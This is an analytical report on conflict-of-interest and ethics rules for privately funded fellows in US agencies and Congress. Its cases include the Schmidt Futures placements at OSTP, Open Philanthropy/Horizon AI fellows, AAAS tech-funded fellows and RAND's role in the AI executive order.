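In August 2021, Elaine Ho, OSTP's deputy chief of staff for workforce, wrote in an internal email that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. She added that he would join OSTP as a "Day One" fellow and that she had already contacted FAS. Grassley (2023), a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley to OSTP's director, quotes Politico's account of the email. Six weeks into the fellowship, Aidinoff reportedly became OSTP's acting chief of staff and the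 fellowship ended.

The email suggests that the government chose Aidinoff, found a funder for him and only then settled the details with the nonprofit that was supposed to employ him. Politico also reported that White House officials sometimes treated FAS and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable.

### What the office's lawyers objected to

Rachel Wallace, then OSTP's general counsel, wrote in internal emails that the ties to Schmidt Futures raised "significant" ethical concerns because Schmidt's investments overlapped with the office's work. According to The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway*, many staff had financial ties to Schmidt Futures, and Wallace told Politico that the legal team was increasingly worried about the power these ties gave Schmidt Futures.

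The staff had several kinds of tie to Schmidt, and different rules apply to each. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and Legal Newsline relay the details from Politico's reporting:

| Person | Tie to Schmidt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Aidinoff | Schmidt Futures helped fund his FAS fellowship | He became acting chief of staff after six weeks |
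| Tom Kalil | He stayed on Schmidt's payroll while he advised OSTP without pay | He left after four months, once others had raised ethics concerns |
| An unnamed staff member | Schmidt Futures funded the staff member's fellowship | OSTP's lawyers urged the staff member to withdraw from it |
| Two other officials | They worked part-time at the Broad Institute, a research center whose board Schmidt chaired | They kept those jobs while at OSTP |

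In March 2022, the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, filed a complaint for Wallace and other staff. It alleged that OSTP's director, Eric Lander, had let staff take outside funding although Wallace had warned that this violated ethics rules, according to The Independent's *Whistleblower alleges bullying, ethical lapses at White House science office*. Lander had resigned the month before, after a White House investigation found that he had bullied staff. He had demoted Wallace to deputy counsel, which the investigation considered appropriate but she called retaliation. Wallace knew the funding arrangements well, but she was also in a personal dispute with Lander.

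A White House official replied that ethics counsel had approved the arrangements, but did not say who the counsel was. The counsel's identity matters because OSTP's general counsel is also its chief ethics official, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2022). If the approval came from Wallace's successor or from lawyers elsewhere in the White House, it would be consistent with her account that she had objected.

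### Schmidt's investments and the replies

Winters lists Schmidt's interests in AI at the time. He had invested in Abacus.AI, the Google spinoff Sandbox AQ and Rebellion Defense, which develops AI for the military and had won government contracts. He also owned 20% of the hedge fund D.E. Shaw and sat on the board of the data company Civis Analytics. Schwerha cites CNBC's reporting that, while chairing the government's AI commission, Schmidt made more than 50 investments in start-ups that used AI.

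Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) denied any undue influence. It described OSTP as "chronically underfunded" and noted that philanthropies had helped staff the government for more than 25 years. It also said that a neutral party distributed the pooled money according to agencies' needs, and that Schmidt Futures had no control over appointments or policies. According to InfluenceWatch, an online guide to donors and advocacy groups, FAS and Schmidt Futures both stressed that no funder provided more than 30% of the project's money. The White House denied that either organization influenced policy.

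Some critics worried more about Schmidt's priorities than his profits. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Politico that the government had invested much more in using AI than in limiting its harmful uses. Winters made a similar argument and wanted Congress to fund agencies enough that they would not need outside groups with conflicts of interest. Both Winters and Schmidt Futures blamed a lack of public money, but they disagreed about whether philanthropy should make up for it.

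### Senator Grassley's letter

Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to OSTP on January 10, 2023, and gave it two weeks to provide:

1. a list of everyone working there under the IPA since the start of the Biden administration, with their titles and duties
2. the same list for people whose salaries FAS had paid in whole or in part
3. records of how OSTP and these people had agreed on goals, benefits, conflict-of-interest laws, salary and supervision
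4. all records that mentioned FAS, the Day One Project, Schmidt, Schmidt Futures or the company behind it
5. all communications with those organizations
6. a description of how OSTP selects people for IPA positions and deals with their conflicts of interest.

Grassley based his main argument on OPM guidance that says the IPA program aims to move employees when this serves "a sound public purpose". In his view, that phrase excludes "serving the interests of corporations or their shareholders". He is right that an agency could not properly arrange a placement to help Rebellion Defense win contracts. But the guidance concerns the purpose of the assignment, which a donor's investments do not establish. A fellow who studies whether AI can score a national school test is doing public work even if a donor to his fellowship owns technology shares.

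Grassley sent similar letters to other agencies, ten in all, according to *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows*, a notice from COSSA, an association of social science organizations. In his letter to the Energy Department, Grassley (2023) wrote that it was unclear why that department had helped find money for a fellow at OSTP. The requests were well chosen, since the assignment agreements would show who employed each fellow and on what terms. But the letters went to the host agencies, whose files may not include the terms of Schmidt Futures' grants to FAS.

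### What happened afterward

Neither Grassley nor OSTP appears to have published an answer to the letter. The Democrats controlled the Senate, so Grassley could not compel one on his own. In April 2022, Protect the Public's Trust requested OSTP's communications with Schmidt Futures, FAS and other organizations. In June, OSTP estimated that it would finish within four weeks, but it had produced no records by December 2, when the group sued.

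OGE inspected OSTP's ethics program for January 2021 to August 2022, a period that covers the disputed placements. Its report does not mention Schmidt, FAS or the fellows, but it does show how much OSTP relies on people from elsewhere. The office had only 27 full-time employees of its own, but 81 people had to file confidential financial disclosure reports. Five of the 18 new staff who had to file did so late, and OSTP then began requiring new staff to file within two weeks of starting. The clearest change of practice on record therefore came from a routine inspection, months before Grassley's letter.

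The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) found the problem again when it sampled the 2024 reports of 25 new filers. Eight had filed late, according to its *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025). Two of the eight had conflicts with their duties that OSTP should have addressed, but the report does not identify them as detailees. All 15 new filers met the deadline in 2025. OGE closed its last recommendations, which concerned ethics training, in its *Ethics Program Review Follow-Up Report* (2026).

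The fellowships continued after the dispute. According to Impala's *Federation of American Scientists*, in the year to June 2023 FAS reported placing 50 fellows in federal agencies and won its largest federal grant, from the Agriculture Department, to run a fellowship program there. An FAS employee on detail to that department would have had to stay out of decisions about the grant. In 2024, the Schmidts founded Schmidt Sciences out of Schmidt Futures, according to the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government.

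### How the placements compare with the rules

The IPA is a plausible legal basis for the program but a doubtful one for Aidinoff's placement. The act allows an eligible nonprofit to send staff to OSTP, and nothing in it forbids Schmidt Futures to fund that nonprofit. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that it placed ten fellows in 2021 through the IPA "and other initiatives", so some may have used another route. If Aidinoff came under the IPA, FAS had to have employed him in a career position for at least 90 days. FAS launched its Impact Fellowship only in March 2021, and OSTP was still arranging his place in August. Unless FAS already employed him in another job, he probably had not served 90 days. FAS also says its fellows are usually contractors, who would not qualify.

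Schmidt Futures pointed to another possible basis, the 1976 law that created OSTP. The law encourages the director to use the personnel of private organizations with their consent. But the passage Schmidt Futures quoted does not mention pay, so it does not by itself create an exception to section 209, the ban on outside pay for government work.

**Salary.** FAS could lawfully pay a fellow whom it properly employed and sent under an IPA agreement. Aidinoff's pay is harder to defend because the August email links Schmidt Futures' money to him by name. If FAS only passed on money that Schmidt Futures had given for him, a prosecutor could argue that Schmidt Futures was the true payer. Schmidt Futures' claim that it had no control over appointments may be accurate, since the government seems to have chosen him, but it doesn't settle who paid him. The grant terms and FAS's payroll records could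 show that. Kalil's outside salary was probably lawful if he had a proper unpaid appointment or served as a special government employee. His four months, even if full-time, would fall within the 130-day limit for special government employees.

**Financial interest.** For a fellow employed by FAS, section 208 treats FAS's financial interests as the fellow's own, but not those of Schmidt or Schmidt Futures. No published evidence shows that Aidinoff worked on a matter that affected FAS's finances. Kalil had a more serious problem because, if Schmidt Futures employed him, he had to stay out of particular matters that affected the company behind it, including through any investments it held. The two officials at the Broad Institute likewise had to avoid decisions on its grants. The Tech Transparency Project also found a fellow at the General Services Administration who was listed on Schmidt Futures'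 staff page at the same time. Without records of what these people worked on, nobody outside government can tell whether they complied.

Under the impartiality rule, a fellow paid only by FAS had no covered relationship with Schmidt Futures, and the rule does not cover broad policy, which is much of OSTP's work. Schmidt's stakes would have mattered if a fellow had worked on, for example, a contract with Rebellion Defense. The Tech Transparency Project notes that FAS placed a fellow at the immigration agency, where Rebellion "appears to have contracts", but does not connect the fellow to any contract. Aidinoff's former fellowship could have mattered more after he became acting chief of staff. For a year, he would have had a covered relationship with FAS, which could have kept him out of agreements to bring in more of its fellows. The public record does not show whether he recused himself.

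FAS named Schmidt Futures first among the funders in its 2021 annual report and published a list of its fellows. Schmidt's spokesperson told Politico that Schmidt had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements". That may well be true, because few requirements applied. Schmidt Futures was a company, so it did not have to publish its grants, and a fellow's disclosure form would normally have named only FAS. The public could learn that Schmidt Futures supported the program, but only a leaked email connected the money to Aidinoff.

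## The 2023 reports on fellows linked to AI safety funders

In a similar investigation published on October 13, 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, Horizon's first backer, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many of the people he interviewed called this a conflict of interest. Most of the examples came from Congress, which has its own rules for fellows. The critics also objected to Open Philanthropy's policy goals, whereas agency ethics rules mostly concern money.

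### What Politico reported

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter, summarized the article four days later. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into AI regulation with help from Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI. Blumenthal was a member of the Judiciary Committee, where plans to license AI had recently emerged. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

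In the executive branch, Politico found current or former fellows at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments. Lazzaro's summary does not describe any of their tasks. The total of more than a dozen also includes people at think tanks, so it overstates the number in government.

Lazzaro accused Open Philanthropy of "covertly wielding influence". This is unfair to the first class of fellows, because Open Philanthropy had already published their names and hosts. According to Open Philanthropy, one of them was a former Nvidia engineer in Heinrich's office whose work included supporting the Senate AI Caucus.

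Open Philanthropy had several ties to AI developers. It gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. His wife, Daniela Amodei, then co-founded Anthropic and became its president. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, invested in Anthropic in 2021. That investment was the clearest financial stake in October 2023, since the OpenAI grant did not buy shares.

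### The legal basis in Congress

The IPA allows nonprofits to pay fellows at federal agencies, but its definition of a federal agency leaves out the House, the Senate and their committees. Congressional offices take fellows under each chamber's own rules. Politico, however, reported that the IPA allows nonprofits to pay fellows on Capitol Hill. Lazzaro repeated this claim, and so did the Washington Examiner two years later.

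The House forbids its members to keep "unofficial office accounts", which hold private money for official business. In 1977, a select committee decided that the ban also covered donated labor, because it saw no logical difference between giving an office money and giving it free services. But the committee made an exception for internships, fellowships and similar programs that mainly educate the participant and do not give special interest groups an undue advantage.

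The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual 2022 Edition* sets conditions for using this exception. A body unconnected to any congressional office should run the program and be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members may choose their fellows, but may not raise money for a program that places fellows in their own offices. They should not give a fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit her sponsor or anyone else she is affiliated with, except by broadening her knowledge. In one of the manual's examples, a drug company keeps paying a scientist while she works for the Science Committee. The committee may accept her help as long as she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company.

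The Senate has a similar test. According to a guide for office administrators by the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021), the supervising senator decides whether a program mainly educates the fellow or mainly gets the office's work done. A fellow who will work full time for more than 90 days must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Her supervisor must report her pay and its source when she starts, every quarter and when she leaves. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* exempts people who normally work less than eight hours a week.

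It is debatable whether an AI fellowship mainly educates the fellow. Open Philanthropy described its fellows as "fully-funded, full-time staff" of their hosts and listed drafting legislation and building coalitions among the activities of congressional fellows. But it also trained and mentored its fellows, and expected most to have no policy experience. The educational purpose is harder to see in Horizon's new senior fellowships. According to Binghamton University, these fellows typically have at least 12 years' experience and will do work such as leading projects and advising senior decision-makers.

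The table compares the rules for a fellow whom a nonprofit pays.

| | House | Senate | Agency, under the IPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the outside pay | Exception to the ban on unofficial office accounts | Senate rules on educational fellowships | Written assignment agreement |
| Main limit on her work | No duties that benefit her sponsor or others with whom she is affiliated | No issues related to the interest of the company or industry that funds her | No particular matter that affects her own finances or her employer's; the impartiality rule |
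| Record of who pays her | No required report | Public report of the source and amount | The agreement, and her disclosure form if she files one |
| Do sections 208 and 209 apply? | No | No | Yes |

The fellow who went from OpenAI to Blumenthal's office would have faced different ethics rules in the executive branch. At the Commerce Department, Section 208 would have barred the fellow from working on a licensing rule for the few companies that train the largest models if the fellow still owned OpenAI shares. Without shares, the fellow could have worked on that rule, but for a year would have had to consider stepping aside from any contract, test or investigation in which OpenAI was a party. Neither rule applies in the Senate, which limits fellows' work according to who funds them now, so a former employer does not count.

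### Funders behind the sponsor

Unlike section 208, the congressional rules on fellows' work can apply to legislation of any scope. But it is unclear whether they cover a foundation that funds a fellow's employer.

The Senate rule covers "the individual company or industry providing such funding", according to *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, an investigation by the Project on Government Oversight (POGO). Open Philanthropy was neither a company nor an industry, so the rule, read literally, did not apply to it. But POGO interprets the Senate's rules as also prohibiting work that creates even the appearance of a conflict of interest.

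POGO applied this reading to a fellow who received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society, a scientific organization that lobbies for nuclear power. The fellow helped a Senate committee with a 2016 energy bill that the society later endorsed. POGO said this appeared to violate Senate rules, although it did not know which parts of the bill the fellow had worked on. The society said it kept its fellows at arm's length and followed the rules. The case for a conflict is stronger here than for a Horizon fellow, because the society itself paid the fellow, lobbied and took a position on the bill. Horizon takes no policy positions, and the policy goals are those of its donors.

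The House's wording could cover more people, because it includes "anyone else with which the individual is affiliated". A foundation that paid a fellow directly, as Open Philanthropy planned to do for some of its 2022 class, might count as affiliated, but a donor to the fellow's employer probably would not. It is also unclear whether a foundation "benefits" when Congress passes a law that the foundation wanted but earns no money from.

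Neither the House nor the Senate requires a fellowship program to disclose its donors. POGO cites a nonprofit that promotes Asian Pacific American political representation. Its fellowship sponsors included Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute, but its fellows' Senate forms named only the nonprofit. A Horizon fellow's form would likewise name only Horizon. Executive branch disclosure has the same gap.

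POGO found poor compliance with the Senate's reporting rules. Of 442 reports the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018, about 14% did not name the source of the pay, and about 14% did not give the amount. POGO also compared the forms with a list of AAAS fellows and found that only half of the 26 Senate fellows in 2017–18 had filed both required forms. These figures predate the AI fellowships, so they do not show whether Horizon's fellows complied.

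Senate fellows must also disclose their finances if their pay, including outside pay, reaches a threshold, which was $132,552 in 2021. Horizon's usual pay of $105,000 in 2023 was below that. The House manual acknowledges that the House technically cannot enforce its rules against people who are not its employees. It recommends that offices get fellows to promise good conduct, and warns members that they may be responsible for what fellows do in their name.

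Past House cases concerned members' use of outside help. In the mid-1990s, the House ethics committee found that a volunteer "informal advisor" to Representative Newt Gingrich did not meet its guidelines because the work was not part of a clearly defined educational program, and it told Gingrich to prevent similar incidents. A member who hosts a fellow from an organized program with real training is much more likely to meet those guidelines.

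### AAAS fellows and technology companies

In December 2023, Politico reported on six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in the Senate with help from the technology industry. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the program's money, according to Asia Business Daily's summary of the story, *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Foundations, other nonprofits and individuals provided the rest. Google and OpenAI had never funded an AAAS technology program before.

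Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, proposed the program to the head of AAAS over dinner in July. Within weeks, AAAS decided to send six experts to Congress that year. Mundie described the program as a personal initiative that he had not discussed with any company he worked for, though he had told "friends" who then chose to support it. AAAS's chief program officer said the companies could not influence whom it hired or where the fellows worked.

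The law firm Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) listed all six of the program's placements on September 5. The fellows worked for Senators Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly, Ron Wyden, Heinrich and Rounds, and for the Senate Banking Committee. Heinrich and Rounds therefore appear in both Politico stories, with one fellow from a program that Open Philanthropy backed and another from a program that AI companies helped fund. Asia Business Daily dates the program to October and places fellows in several offices, including Schumer's, which is not on Akin Gump's list.

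Tim Stretton of POGO objected to both arrangements. He said of AAAS that staff should not work in offices that write laws benefiting the companies or industries that fund them, even indirectly. This objection fits the AAAS program better than Horizon's, because AI companies have a financial interest in AI law. It also fits the Senate rule's wording about an "industry providing such funding". If applied strictly, that rule would have kept the AAAS fellows from working on AI, unless the Senate treated the pooled money as AAAS's own.

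The AAAS program depended less on any single donor than Horizon did. Five companies together gave 35%, an average of 7% each, while Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, provided about 99% of Horizon's income in 2022. Horizon, which employed its fellows, therefore risked more by displeasing its main donor, although the AAAS fellows' funders had more to gain financially.

### RAND and the executive order

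Politico's other December story was about the think tank RAND and President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on October 30, 2023. RAND played a key role in drafting the order, including its reporting requirements for AI developers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Open Philanthropy had given RAND about $16 million that year for work on risks from advanced AI and related subjects. RAND's spokesperson replied that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results.

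A letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), signed by its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, cites Politico's finding that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section with the reporting requirements. According to the letter, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, openly admitted that RAND had helped the White House draft the order, but a spokesperson later described RAND's work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also pointed out that the order included all six policies that a RAND official had recommended to Congress in September 2023. This overlap could mean that RAND persuaded the White House or that the two already agreed, so the written drafts are better evidence of influence.

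Anthropic and OpenAI did not fund Open Philanthropy, so Cruz was wrong to call it "the charitable arm of these AI companies". But there were links between the organizations. Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and sat on Horizon's board.

The letter gave RAND until September 27, 2024, to explain its role in the order and identify everyone who had worked on it. Cruz also asked for the names of people whom other organizations had paid to work at RAND since January 2021. That would include any Horizon fellow whose salary Horizon paid.

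The RAND story contains stronger evidence of influence on the executive branch than the story about fellows, but it is about researchers outside government. A RAND researcher who sends the White House a draft is not a detailee. Unless the government has appointed her, sections 208 and 209 do not apply to her, and she does not have to file an executive branch disclosure form. A foundation can therefore help shape an executive order by funding outside researchers, who are subject to fewer ethics rules.

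### The argument for a conflict of interest

The critics' argument about Open Philanthropy has four steps:

1. Open Philanthropy has a stake in AI policy.
2. It pays the fellows.
3. People who depend on a funder's money tend to give advice that suits the funder.
4. A fellow who advises the government on AI policy therefore has a conflict of interest.

Open Philanthropy had policy goals. In 2021, it announced that the fellowship was meant to expand the community working on both US policy and its own "longtermism-motivated work", especially on AI and biosecurity. (Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future should be a key moral priority.) A financial motive is harder to establish. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing system, so licensing would entrench existing monopolies. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout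 Washington*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, relays Raji's view that Open Philanthropy favored licensing because it would help companies in its own network.

Raji's economic point is plausible, because large companies can more easily bear the cost of getting a license. Moskovitz could therefore profit from licensing through his stake in Anthropic, but the effect is uncertain because a licensing agency could also delay or reject Anthropic's models. Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk by 2017, about four years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, which suggests that profit was not the original motive. He could still benefit financially from a policy he sincerely supports.

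Some critics also worried that attention to long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would restrict technology companies. A fellow could cause this distraction even if her funder owned no shares in any company.

### Who paid and who chose the fellows

Politico correctly described Open Philanthropy as the source of the fellows' salaries, though Horizon was running the program by October 2023. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that the organization had taken an active part in choosing fellows.

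The calls for applicants complicate his account. The first call, in 2021, listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" among the main selection criteria. Open Philanthropy (2022) removed the word "longtermist" and a sentence about expanding the community around its longtermist work, which made the wording easier for an outsider to accept. But sufficient alignment with the funder's priorities in "AI, biosecurity, and other global risks" was still a criterion.

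The first application form also asked candidates how their interests and plans fit Open Philanthropy's goals for technology. The organizers said in Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, that they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared its focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies. They said their selection process differed in this way from those of AAAS and TechCongress. They also looked for skill at policy work and the ability to work with people who disagreed.

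Levine could still be right that Open Philanthropy's own staff did not screen candidates, if consultants applied criteria that Open Philanthropy had approved. But an organization that sets the criteria influences who gets in. The 2022 call was for placements starting in 2023, so some of the fellows in Politico's story probably applied through it.

Horizon has since told the Washington Examiner that it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment and that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". The old calls show that the program originally favored people who shared its funder's priorities, but Horizon could have changed the criteria when it took over.

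### Evidence that money shaped advice

A funder could influence a fellow's advice in two ways. The fellow might say what the funder wants to hear because she hopes for another year's money or a later grant. This pressure was possible under the original terms, which required Open Philanthropy's agreement for a second year. The funder might also choose fellows who already agree with it, which would make pressure unnecessary.

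The published evidence mostly supports the second possibility. The calls for applicants show that programs selected people for shared priorities, while neither Lazzaro nor the Washington Examiner identifies a fellow who changed her advice to please a donor. The Examiner's source close to Horizon said the fellows held a wide range of views and that some were skeptical of the movement behind the funding. The source may be partial to Horizon, but some fellows have published essays that criticize predictions of an AI apocalypse or argue against burdensome regulation.

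Horizon's usual defense is that the host office directs each fellow's work. This addresses the accusation that Open Philanthropy gives fellows orders, but it is a weaker response to the concern about selection, because a supervisor who assigns the work may not be able to judge it. An office that takes a fellow because nobody there understands AI may not notice when her advice reflects only one side of a debate among experts.

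Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot offers a better defense by pointing to the shortage of staff. Without a fellow, the office might get its advice from a company's lobbyist, whose financial interest is much clearer.

### Whether a policy goal is a conflict

Even if selection affects the advice an office receives, the fellow does not necessarily have a conflict of interest. In ethics law, a conflict usually means that an official's private interests are at odds with her public duty. A fellow who believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and would believe it without the salary, is expressing an opinion, and the impartiality rule does not treat an opinion as a reason to recuse herself.

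Stretton told Politico that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to help write laws about AI. Taken literally, this describes the AAAS program better than Horizon, which reportedly takes no corporate money. But his argument also applies to foundations. A foundation that pays for staff gets an opportunity that other groups with opinions on AI lack, even if it gives those staff no instructions. This is a reasonable objection to how the government gets its experts.

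Recusal is a poor remedy for that problem, because a Horizon fellow who had to avoid every policy on which her funder had a view could hardly work on AI. An office could instead consult people with different views, use fellows from several programs or hire its own expert. Recusal is more useful when a specific contract or test could affect a funder's investments.

The table separates the criticisms that apply to agencies from those that apply mainly to Congress.

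| Criticism | In Congress | In an agency |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows help write laws that their funders want | Applies directly; the chambers' rules cover benefits to sponsors | Applies to regulations and policy papers, but a policy goal is not a financial interest |
| A fellow came directly from an AI company | The limit on fellows' work does not cover a former employer | The impartiality rule applies for a year; section 208 applies if she still owns shares |
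| The public cannot see who funds the sponsor | Applies; the House does not even require a report naming the sponsor | Applies; disclosure forms name only the employer |
| Outside groups pay for government work | The chambers allow it for educational programs | Section 209 generally forbids it, but the IPA lets the employer pay |

### Export controls

In 2025, the Washington Examiner reported on Horizon again, focusing on export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. It connected the fellowships to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members worry about AI and support these controls. The Examiner identified the data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security and a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee whose published profile mentioned work "supporting export controls".

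The Examiner also looked into the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defense bill. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about Nvidia's relationship with China. Banks's office did not reply when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the GAIN AI Act.

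That silence is weak evidence, because national security hawks favor export controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, and a Republican senator could easily have arrived at the bill without a fellow's help. The Examiner counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so the program is hard to describe as partisan.

Banks's bill is a better example of a possible financial stake than export controls in general. American AI developers need advanced chips, so priority over foreign buyers could help Anthropic and its investors. But it would also help many other American companies, including Anthropic's competitors, and the link between Anthropic and one Senate fellow, through Moskovitz and Horizon, is indirect.

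Only the fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security was subject to the executive branch rules. General research like his on AI and biology is broad policy work, so neither section 208 nor the impartiality rule would usually keep him from it. If he had worked on a rule aimed at a few chipmakers, section 208 would have applied to any shares he owned in them and to any effect on Horizon's finances, but not to Moskovitz's investments. If the bureau had asked him to help decide whether one company could export a particular chip, he should also have considered whether the decision's effect on a funder's investments could raise doubts about his impartiality.

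The Examiner also noted that fellows' influence can outlast the fellowship, because many receive job offers from their hosts or other government offices. Both fellows whose profiles mentioned export controls received such offers. A former fellow on a government salary no longer depends on Horizon for income, so this objection is about her views and contacts. Open Philanthropy had hoped for such careers from the start. It expected some fellows to stay in policy and others to take AI governance jobs at technology companies or effective altruist organizations, and it thought "continuing social ties" would matter.

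### The debate over independent expertise

By 2026, the discussion had widened from Horizon's donors to why Congress needs donor-funded experts. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reported that state legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year and that two members of Congress had published a draft law of nearly 270 pages on frontier models. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described a shortage of technical talent, "especially on the right". His organization runs its own fellowship to train conservative staff already in Congress or the administration.

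Companies also advise Congress. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. Much of Meta's and Google's spending concerned subjects other than AI, so the totals overstate how much was spent on AI rules. But they support Zwetsloot's point that an office without a fellow may hear mostly from industry.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, considers privately funded technology fellowships broadly positive, especially when they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asked why Congress depends on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Congress does have that power. It sets the budgets of its own support agencies, and it ran the Office of Technology Assessment for 23 years. That office produced about 750 reports and cost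 $22 million a year when it closed in 1995, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million.

The Government Accountability Office took over part of this work in 2019 with a science and technology team that has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. A larger team would reduce Congress's need for privately funded experts, but it would do less for agencies, which need people to test models and write rules every day. One example for agencies is Britain's AI Security Institute, which is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits and so can compete for technical staff without asking a foundation to pay them.

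Fellowship sponsors can reduce the problem sooner and with little difficulty. When POGO reviewed the Senate's records, it had two fellows of its own on House committees. It published each fellow's stipend, dates and supervising office, and had each one agree not to work on issues that would benefit POGO. Its staff could discuss only pay, personnel and administrative matters with them. Horizon could easily adopt the publication and contact rules. Barring fellows from working on issues that interest its donors would be much harder, since many donors give to Horizon because they care about AI policy.
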